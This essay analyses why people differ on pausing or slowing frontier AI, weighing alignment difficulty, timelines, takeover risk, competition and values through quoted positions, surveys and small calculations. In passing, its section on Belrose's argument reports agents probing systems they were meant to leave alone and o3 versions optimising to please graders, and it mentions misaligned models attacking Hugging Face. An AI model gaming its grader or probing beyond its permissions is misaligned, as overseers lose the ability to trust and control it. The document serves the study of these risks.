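| Thomas Larsen | AI could cause an existential catastrophe | No pause yet, but government powers to stop dangerous projects | A pause helps only if people use it to set up lasting rules |
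| Anonymous researcher at a major AI company | Unclear whether AIs will be easier or harder to control than people | Conditional pause | Researchers would have better models, and more people would support it |
| Christiano | Might turn out to be extremely difficult | Conditional commitments, backed by regulation | Warning signs would probably come before a catastrophe |
| Holden Karnofsky | Companies are not ready | Conditional commitments, though he would pause the whole world if he could | A partial pause might not help |
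| Manheim | Serious danger within a few years, from misuse as well as loss of control | A pause starting in about two years, until there is a treaty | Treaties take years to negotiate |
| Holly Elmore | Companies should have to show that their systems are safe | A pause now | The public can understand and support a simple demand |
| Bensinger | Smarter-than-human AI built soon would almost certainly kill everyone | A pause on large training runs now | It would do so whoever built it |
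| Leahy and Gabe | More than a 10% chance that everyone dies if progress continues | A complete stop now | No sane world would accept that risk |

### Where the simple rule fits and where it fails

Belrose and Bensinger fit the rule that people who expect alignment to be harder favour slower progress. The rule also helps to explain a dispute over what Bensinger and Elmore wanted. Alexander described them as favouring a complete ban on frontier research until someone had completely solved alignment, even if that took centuries. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader objected that the two differed from others mainly in expecting powerful systems to remain unsafe until then. If they were right, a pause that lasted until people agreed on safety would turn into a ban, but if they were wrong, people would come to agree that some systems were safe and the pause would end.

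Christiano similarly wrote of his own proposal that very good scaling policies would require "a much longer pause" if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult. People can therefore agree on a rule for when to stop and still expect very different delays.

Some other positions in the table are harder to explain by beliefs about alignment difficulty. Manheim wanted to start early because diplomacy is slow, and Larsen wanted to put off a pause until it would be useful. Barnett's fear of a permanent ban would be reasonable whether alignment was easy or hard. The anonymous researcher wrote that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment wouldn't change their views on pausing. They cared about whether a pause would let people do better than they otherwise would.

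Overall estimates of the danger don't predict people's positions on a pause well either. Leahy and Gabe thought a risk above 10% was reason enough to stop everything. One commenter on their essay noted that Amodei had recently implied a risk of 10% to 25% in an interview, yet Amodei saw little sense in a pause.

### What people wanted and what they asked for

Several supporters of conditional pauses would have preferred something much stricter. The anonymous researcher thought the best outcome might be a permanent ban on progress towards human-level AI, perhaps with a single closely monitored government project, but set this aside as unrealistic. Karnofsky would have paused AI development worldwide if the decision had been his. Christiano thought a united world could reduce the risk significantly further with a long, well-enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware.

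In the table, supporters of conditional pauses look like moderates about alignment difficulty, but some were pessimists who had compromised for political reasons. The rule that people who think alignment is harder want AI to advance more slowly may therefore describe what they would choose without political constraints better than what they ask for in public.

Leahy and Gabe considered such compromises dishonest. They claimed that many people in AI safety privately wanted all AI progress to stop but publicly endorsed scaling policies to keep their influence, and they singled out Christiano for his silence. Christiano published a post describing his ideal global pause that autumn. One commenter replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most people at the organisations named in the essay really wanted a stop, and worried that such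 accusations would treat honest disagreement as lying.

If Leahy and Gabe were right about how common this was, public positions made the link between pessimism about alignment and wanting slower AI progress look weaker than it was. Nobody can tell how much weaker, because the only evidence is their own accounts of private conversations.

### A dispute about effort

In the discussion under his post, Christiano estimated that very good scaling policies, enforced internationally, could cut the risk tenfold. One commenter called this "wild", mainly because of how hard alignment might be. The commenter reasoned that if outcomes depend mostly on how hard the problem is, even a pause of several years would rarely save people. The commenter estimated that a strong international treaty would lower the risk only from about 60% to about 50%.

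Christiano replied that a world that had paused a $10 trillion industry for years would make far more effort than usual, perhaps a thousand times more than a low-effort one. The value of that depends on the range of possible difficulties. Suppose alignment needs more effort than people would normally make, and the amount is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next *n* factors of ten. A thousandfold increase covers three of those factors, so

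share of failures prevented = 3/*n*.

If *n* is 15, a thousandfold increase in effort prevents 20% of failures, and if *n* is 4, it prevents 75%. The commenter first guessed that this much extra effort would remove at most about 5% of the risk, but later thought 20% was reasonable. In March 2026 the commenter added that the forecast about the treaty no longer reflected their view.

Both of them thought alignment might be extremely hard, but they disagreed about how often a great effort would determine whether it succeeded. A single estimate of difficulty would miss that disagreement, even though the value of a long pause depends more on how often effort would be decisive than on the average difficulty.

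### Belrose's "white box" argument

Belrose was optimistic in 2023 because of an argument that Belrose believed was new. Parents and animal trainers can't see or rewrite what happens inside a brain, so they rely on examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children still grow up fairly decent. Belrose argued that developers can do better because a neural network is a "white box", meaning they can read and change every number in it.

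The most important tool for changing those numbers is gradient descent. If θ stands for all the numbers in a network and *L* for its error on the training task, each step of training is

new θ = old θ − *η* × ∇*L*,

where ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error grows fastest and *η* sets the size of the step. Every part of the network that affects the error gets an adjustment. Belrose concluded that a model could hardly hide a plan to kill people from this process. The plan wouldn't help it win approval from human graders, and training tends to favour the simplest network that does well, so it would probably fade away.

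The formula's weakness is that it contains only the error. If a hidden motive doesn't affect the training score, only the preference for simplicity works against it. If the motive improves the score, gradient descent strengthens it. The evidence from 2026 points to this second possibility. OpenAI said its training had reinforced agents' attempts to probe systems they were supposed to leave alone, and versions of o3 became more focused on pleasing their grader as reinforcement learning went on. People can use gradient descent to change a model's motives without knowing which ones they are encouraging.

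Being able to read every number in a network also doesn't mean understanding what the numbers do. But part of Belrose's case has held up well. Training Claude on advice about ethical dilemmas improved its behaviour in quite different situations, as one would expect if training can instil general values and not just particular habits.

Belrose's argument also depended on gradual progress, because Belrose thought almost all the danger of catastrophic misalignment came from a fast takeoff. Belrose expected a slow one because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Anyone who still accepts that reasoning should be more worried now that AI is speeding up AI research. But Belrose also feared that enforcing a global pause might bring tyranny, and so could become pessimistic about alignment and still oppose a pause. Belrose is therefore a less convincing example of the simple rule than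 it first appears.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei went from seeing little sense in a pause to calling for slower progress, mostly because of his estimates of how fast AI is advancing and how useful current models are. The attack on Hugging Face also raised his estimate of what misaligned models might do in the near future. His general view of alignment seems to have changed less. In his November essay, he still rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a chance of disaster that developers can't change. He also still calls a pause infeasible, so political feasibility doesn't explain the change.

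Amodei's commercial position changed as well. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when he made his proposal, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A slowdown can help a leading company stay ahead. In 2023, when OpenAI was ahead, a pause could have kept Anthropic behind. Self-interest would therefore predict both of his positions about as well as his stated reasons do.

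That doesn't show his reasons are insincere. Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators and delayed its own training without waiting for competitors to do the same. But his explanation of why a pause made little sense in 2023 comes from a 2026 essay, written when he knew how the models had developed, and it may leave out reasons that mattered at the time.

Other people in the debate had interests too. Karnofsky began *We're not ready* by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

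### Christiano's condition

Christiano's change looks larger. In 2023 he thought the risk was still low enough that companies and countries could justify continuing AI development if they had a good enough plan for noticing and responding to greater danger. By November 2026 he wanted the labs to pause further progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets (interview in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He feared that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during development, and that the labs would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

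He had sharply raised his estimate of how fast AI would advance. He now thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and says it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

There is less sign that Christiano's view of alignment difficulty has changed. He told Patel that no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

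He may not have changed his rule for when to pause either. In 2023 he wanted developers to pause if their protections were clearly inadequate, and he now thinks their security is inadequate for what they may build within months. His apparent shift from supporting conditional commitments to supporting a pause may simply mean he decided that the condition had been met.

Self-interest is a less likely explanation for Christiano's position than for Amodei's, because a pause would restrict research at OpenAI, whose board Christiano had recently joined. He gave the interview as a private citizen.

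### The AI Futures Project's new urgency

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which describes a scenario where the United States and China agree to slow down around 2030. Four months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said the best course was an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Lifland and colleagues had changed their forecasts largely because of a report by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

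Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole group now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, a deal that starts in 2030 would come too late.

This could make a pause more urgent even if their estimate of alignment difficulty hasn't changed. They say companies are not on track to align such a researcher, but the group was already pessimistic in July. The long-term aim hasn't changed much either, since Lifland still wants a pause to lead to Plan A or Plan S. In the 2023 debate, Larsen said a pause was useful only for setting up better governance. Larsen has since joined the group, and its proposed pause has much the same purpose.

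Faster progress also makes conditional pauses less attractive to them. Westover compares waiting for a model to fail a safety review to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Such a review also doesn't stop someone from stealing a company's research methods before it has built a dangerous model. These objections to a conditional pause were weaker in 2023, when dangerous models seemed further away.

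### An advocate who became warier

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* is by a writer who moved the other way after the attack on Hugging Face. The writer had supported a pause but became less confident after a long conversation with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs.

Antra and the author both thought AI was advancing too fast. The arguments that made the author more cautious about a pause were mostly about whether it would last and how politics would affect it. Antra doubted that governments could regulate the training of new AIs for more than three or four years before someone broke the rules. The temptation to cheat would be much greater than with nuclear weapons, because a secret AI would be useful immediately, while secret nuclear weapons have little everyday use. Politics could also make a pause almost impossible to end, and if people treated AIs as enemies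 during it, the AIs might come to treat people the same way.

The author concluded that starting a pause before any new crisis was probably neither feasible nor useful, but still considered Plan A a very reasonable starting point. The author's timeline has treaties and significant capabilities slowdowns in 2028, with a gradual return to the frontier after 2035. So the change was in political feasibility, and it affected the kind of slowdown the author wanted more than its total length.

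Antra also suggested why the two of them might still disagree. A pause would exchange many uncertain chances of a good outcome for a few safer ones, which antra thought made sense only for someone very pessimistic about what would happen otherwise. On that view, alignment difficulty still matters because it determines how good the chances are without a pause.

### How much the changes of mind can show

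Two of the clearest shifts towards a pause happened within about a week of each other. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats the new forecasts by Christiano and the AI Futures Project as reactions to the same METR report. If they were, the two shifts are not really independent tests of whether beliefs drive positions.

Mowshowitz also thinks much of the updating was overdue. AI companies had already described how fast their research was moving, and he asks why people needed METR to confirm it. They may have trusted an outside evaluator more. They may also have found it easier to change their minds once others they respected had done so, in which case METR's report would explain the timing of the updates better than their cause.

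Some people's positions did not change. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) still expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current methods, and still wanted an aggressive policy response. They also said they couldn't comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. People who already want a stop can hardly become more cautious when they expect AI sooner, so the effect of shorter forecasts is easiest to see among people who were willing to wait.

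People who disagree about how fast AI will advance sometimes agree about what to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes a November debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thinks there is a better than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and doesn't expect full automation until around 2040. They agreed that the world needs a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty will be necessary. A 20% chance may justify preparing for a slowdown even if it doesn't justify starting one.

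### What AI researchers in general wanted

People who argue publicly about a pause aren't a random sample of those who build or study AI. They may hold unusually strong views, and debate organizers often want a range of opinions.

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, the research organisation that Katja Grace co-founded, surveyed a much broader group of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked, among other things, what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. That assumption removes the fear of falling behind a rival.

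About 35% of researchers preferred a slower pace, though only 5% chose "much slower". Another 27% preferred the current speed, and 38% wanted faster progress. Yet 57% thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. If these figures are representative, at least 22% of researchers thought alignment was unusually hard but didn't want AI to slow down.

That figure is a minimum, and the totals fit either a strong link between the two beliefs or no link. If everyone who wanted a slower pace also thought alignment unusually hard, then 61% of those who thought it hard wanted a slower pace, and nobody else did. If there was no link, the share was 35% in both groups.

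The same problem arises with estimates of risk. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. At least a few of them must have been content with the current pace or wanted a faster one, but measuring how closely risk estimates and preferred speed were related would require comparing each person's answers.

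The survey also predates the acceleration that alarmed Amodei, Christiano and the AI Futures Project. If expected speed matters as much to other researchers as it did to them, many who were content with the pace in 2023 would want a slower pace today, even if they thought alignment was no harder than before.

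## Why do people who agree about difficulty want opposite speeds?

In the 2023 debate, one commenter on Belrose's essay argued that the difficulty of alignment doesn't imply much about whether slowing AI down is good. The commenter, a pessimist, wanted people to stop arguing about how hard the problem was and work out what they should do at each level of difficulty. Another reader replied that if alignment were certain to succeed, slowing down would only postpone the benefits, but didn't know how likely failure would have to be before slowing down made sense. The reader thought that people who care a lot about the distant future might want to slow down even if they were very optimistic.

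### When alignment looks very hard

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing AI research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as careful (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). But he didn't resign, and said he believed the company was trying its best.

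The two men seem to disagree more about the company than about alignment. Coxon thought its safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure on it, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such a technology. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call the work fake.

Someone can work at an AI company without wanting AI to advance quickly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained in late 2025 why he was joining a company that he thought had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have AIs solve the alignment problem, and working through that plan in detail had made him more pessimistic. He thought the benefits of superintelligence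 couldn't justify the current risk, and that the only viable excuse for building it was that somebody else would anyway. He would support worldwide restraint, but he didn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own.

A small calculation shows when the excuse works. Suppose a careful company has a chance *w* of reaching superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is *c* if it wins and *u* if a less careful rival does, and its presence in the race adds *s* to the risk by making everyone hurry. If it drops out, the risk is *u*. Staying in is better if

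*w* × (*u* − *c*) > *s*.

With invented values of 50% for *w*, 50% for *u* and 30% for *c*, the company should stay unless it adds more than ten percentage points to the risk. If alignment is so hard that *u* is 99% and *c* is 95%, the limit falls to two points. Extreme pessimists therefore have little reason to care who wins. This is why the argument about rivals doesn't persuade someone like Bensinger, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it. The argument is most persuasive to people who think alignment is hard enough to be frightening but easy enough for care to make a difference.

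Nobody has measured *w* or *s*. Carlsmith felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he noted that one should also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. One reader thought his post sounded like a full justification for turning down the job at Anthropic, and wanted him to work toward a treaty.

Amodei has another reason for staying in, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a careful company also lowers *u*. But Amodei admits that leading the race speeds up the whole field as well as giving Anthropic more influence, so leading could also raise *s*.

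All this concerns what one company should do while others continue. If everyone could stop together, Carlsmith would want superintelligence to wait until people understood far better how to build it safely, which is close to what MIRI wants. He rejects the idea that Anthropic should stop to set the policy it hopes others will follow, because some developers say they will go ahead regardless.

### When delay looks useless, or aims at the wrong thing

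Other people expect control of AI to fail but see no use in waiting. A commenter on the forum LessWrong compared AI safety to the protection on game consoles and phones, which is trivially easy in theory. The people who break in almost never crack the encryption, but instead find mistakes in how engineers implemented it. The commenter expected engineers to invent a perfect method of controlling AI early on, and expected it to fail through similar mistakes, so a pause would probably teach people nothing useful. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related reason for not bothering, which is that if safety work is nearly useless ahead of time, a delay may be harmless but would gain little.

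Someone who wants a halt can accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, that if people can learn only from failures nobody would survive, they should stay away from superintelligence altogether. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people could learn enough about those failures from ones they would survive.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is very worried about AI and wants the dangerous kind to come later, but he thinks some delays would do harm by slowing the wrong thing. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he doubts that dangerous AI will come from large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. He expects it to need new algorithms, which might then run on no more computing power than GPT-4 used, or far less. He therefore thinks a pause on giant training runs is "probably counterproductive", because researchers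 who can't build bigger models will put more effort into better algorithms. He would rather persuade them to publish less. In 2023 Bensinger, who was at least as worried, wanted this sort of pause.

Byrnes wrote in June 2026 that he basically stood by the post. Claude is doing a growing share of Anthropic's research. That is compatible with his view, since he allows that LLMs may keep getting better at some things, but it weakens his case against a pause. If LLMs help researchers find new algorithms, limiting LLMs could slow that search too. MIRI's draft treaty would also address much of his objection to a pause by restricting research as well as training runs.

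### When alignment looks manageable

At the Davos meeting in January 2026, Hassabis called the technical side of safety a "very tractable problem if we have the time and space", according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He also said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could adapt. That week, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world would join. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). This is consistent with his position in 2023, when he dismissed the six-month pause because only the signatories would stop.

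Belrose was also optimistic about alignment in 2023 but opposed a pause. Hassabis's optimism depends on having enough time, while Belrose's depended on researchers being able to test their ideas on new models. A pause would give researchers more time but deprive them of new models. Both might say that alignment is fairly easy, but that would leave out the condition that determines how fast each wants AI to advance.

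They also had different pauses in mind. Hassabis was answering a question about a pause that everyone had joined. Belrose, replying to a critic in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, thought it highly unlikely that enough countries would back a pause, so governments would either pause with too small a coalition or give up. Karnofsky, who was more pessimistic than Belrose, had a similar worry. He feared in *We're not ready* that campaigning for a pause would produce one in only some countries.

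At Davos with Hassabis, Amodei said he expected AI to surpass people at everything in perhaps one or two years, and wished they had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. Asked why he didn't just slow down, he said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was very confident that they could work that out. His proposal in September that companies in democracies slow down together, while the United States keeps its export controls, follows the same reasoning. He could make it without thinking that alignment had become harder, as long as he thought the West had some time to spare.

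### How one assumption reverses the answer

The clearest example of a reversal is *Guys I might be an e/acc*, whose writer had mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then wondered whether to support a pause. An e/acc, or "effective accelerationist", wants technology to advance faster. The writer assumes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that superintelligence is 40 years away, that a ten-year pause would halve the risk, and that a superintelligence that goes well would end death at once.

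| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths before superintelligence, at 60 million a year | 2.4 billion | 3 billion |
| Expected deaths from AI, out of 8 billion people | 800 million | 400 million |
| Total | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |

The writer weakly opposed the pause because it would cause 200 million more deaths than it would prevent. The writer cares very little whether humanity continues after everyone now alive has died, and would put 100 times as much effort into reducing the chance of 200 million deaths as into reducing the chance that humanity peacefully dies out.

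A reader who does value future people pointed out that if a trillion of them might live after superintelligence arrives, lowering the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point saves a billion in expectation. The pause lowers the risk by five points, so it comes out ahead once someone counts more than four billion future people, about 30 years of births at today's rate, as equal to the living. The writer and the reader can agree on every number in the table and still want opposite speeds because they value future people differently.

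The answer would also reverse if the pause cut the risk from 10% to 2% instead of 5%. A ten-year delay adds 600 million ordinary deaths, or 7.5% of the world's population, so an 8-point cut in risk would save lives overall even without counting future people. If only people alive today count, each year of delay has to lower the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worth it. Another reader noted that the 200 million is only about 6% of the total, so small errors in the guesses could change the result. The writer agreed, and said the exercise had mostly shown how uncertain the answer was.

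Bostrom has reached both answers, depending on whose interests he counts. His recent advice to wait only briefly is based on the interests of people alive today. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also cites his 2003 paper, which showed that if future generations count too, even very long delays to technology can in theory be best, provided they make humanity more likely to survive.

Living people don't all have the same interests either. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, and someone very poor has less to lose if a launch goes wrong. Both have selfish reasons to want superintelligence sooner than a healthy young person does. Bostrom notes that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier date. They should favour a much later date if they think a full life is about 70 years and anything beyond that adds little.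 On that view a launch mainly endangers the young, who haven't had their 70 years. Bostrom rejects the view, partly because many people over 80 put a high value on living longer.

### If alignment is impossible

A few people think no amount of research will solve alignment. *Open letter to doomers* calls alignment "literally and completely" impossible and says the only way to stop human-level AI is to convince as many people as it takes, perhaps everyone on Earth.

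A commenter on LessWrong who holds nearly the same view compares superintelligence to a diagnosis of advanced cancer, where the only question is how many good years the patient has left. *Homo erectus* died out in competition with smarter relatives, and the commenter thinks people would have about as much luck aligning a superintelligence as *Homo erectus* would have had aligning us. At best, the commenter thinks, people would end up like house pets, whose owners have them spayed without asking them. The comparison with *Homo erectus* leaves out an important difference, because people design AIs and *Homo erectus* didn't design *Homo sapiens*. But people would give up some of that advantage if they let AIs design their own successors.

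This commenter values a halt for the extra years of life it gives people, not for the research it allows, so even a short one is worthwhile. A halt that collapses after five years has mostly failed if alignment needs 20 years of research. But if superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, the same halt has given eight billion people five more years of life, and it doesn't matter much how fast AI advances afterwards.

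Yudkowsky and Soares also want an indefinite ban, but they would use the time to prepare. Bostrom reports that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the arrival of superintelligence. If that worked, they would have a reason to end the ban.

Even when a pause would give people more years to live, they may disagree about its value depending on whether they count deaths or years of life. In the discussion of the e/acc calculation, one reader asked about a case in which everyone dies regardless and a pause only delays this by ten years. The pause would prevent no deaths and add 600 million, but it would also add about 80 billion years of life. The reader thought ten more years was obviously better. The writer first said it would be better for the end to come sooner, then decided that it made little difference as long as the population stayed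 the same size.

### Who would hold the power

Many people on all sides fear that AI will give someone too much power, but they disagree about who. Amodei worries most about authoritarian states, while Belrose feared the world authority that would enforce a pause. Coxon thinks the companies already have too much say, and Carlsmith thinks no company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living person. Ideally, Carlsmith wouldn't let any single government do so either, though he isn't sure that is achievable. He also worries that restraining AI could itself concentrate power.

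People who agree about how hard alignment is differ partly about other facts, such as whether inspectors could enforce a halt without becoming a world police force. But they may also differ about how bad a dictatorship would be. Suppose a halt lowers the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of a permanent world dictatorship by 15. Someone who thinks the dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction should support the halt, while someone who thinks it would be just as bad should oppose it.

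People also disagree about whether a delay would make the world's other dangers worse. Bostrom warns that a pause would leave people exposed for longer to existing AI, which more advanced AI might have helped them defend against. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, written after the alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that a slower spread of AI would give people time to repair computer systems before AI-driven attacks break them. It proposes stretching the progress made in 2025 over five to ten years. One reason it gives is that if AI replaced most office workers within a decade, workers would need time to retrain and governments would need time to set up a living wage. Someone sure that alignment is easy could still want a slowdown for that reason.

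### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and some evidence would help with each of them.

| Disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Does a year of delay lower the risk much? | Whether researchers fix serious faults faster than they find new ones during a slowdown |
| Would rivals stop? | A short trial agreement with inspections |
| Does a careful company make the race safer? | Whether rivals copy its safety practices, and whether they speed up to match its models |
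| Will the dangerous AI grow out of today's LLMs? | Whether LLMs begin to find new research directions of their own |
| Do other dangers grow during a delay? | Whether AI-assisted attacks get worse while the best models stay the same |

Some of this evidence will be hard to get. People who expect rivals to cheat have little reason to risk a trial agreement, so they may never find out whether they were wrong. Fully testing the claim that alignment is impossible would require building a superintelligence.

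Experiments cannot settle how much the unborn should count, whether to measure a catastrophe in deaths or in years of life, or whether a company may gamble with everyone's life if it honestly believes it is lowering the risk. Even if Carlsmith and Coxon agreed that Anthropic makes the world slightly safer, Coxon could still object that nobody had given the company permission to take that gamble.

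Differences in values may matter less for a short delay than for a long one. Carlsmith thinks that even someone entirely selfish would probably benefit from delaying superintelligence for at least a few years while people learn more about safety. In Bostrom's models, such a delay is also beneficial if the risk starts high and research lowers it quickly enough, but not if research achieves almost nothing. So for the first few years, people who care only about the living and people who care about all future generations might want the same speed if they agreed on how much each year would reduce the risk. After that, the first group would begin to think the remaining risk was worth taking, while the second would still have nearly everything it cares about at stake.
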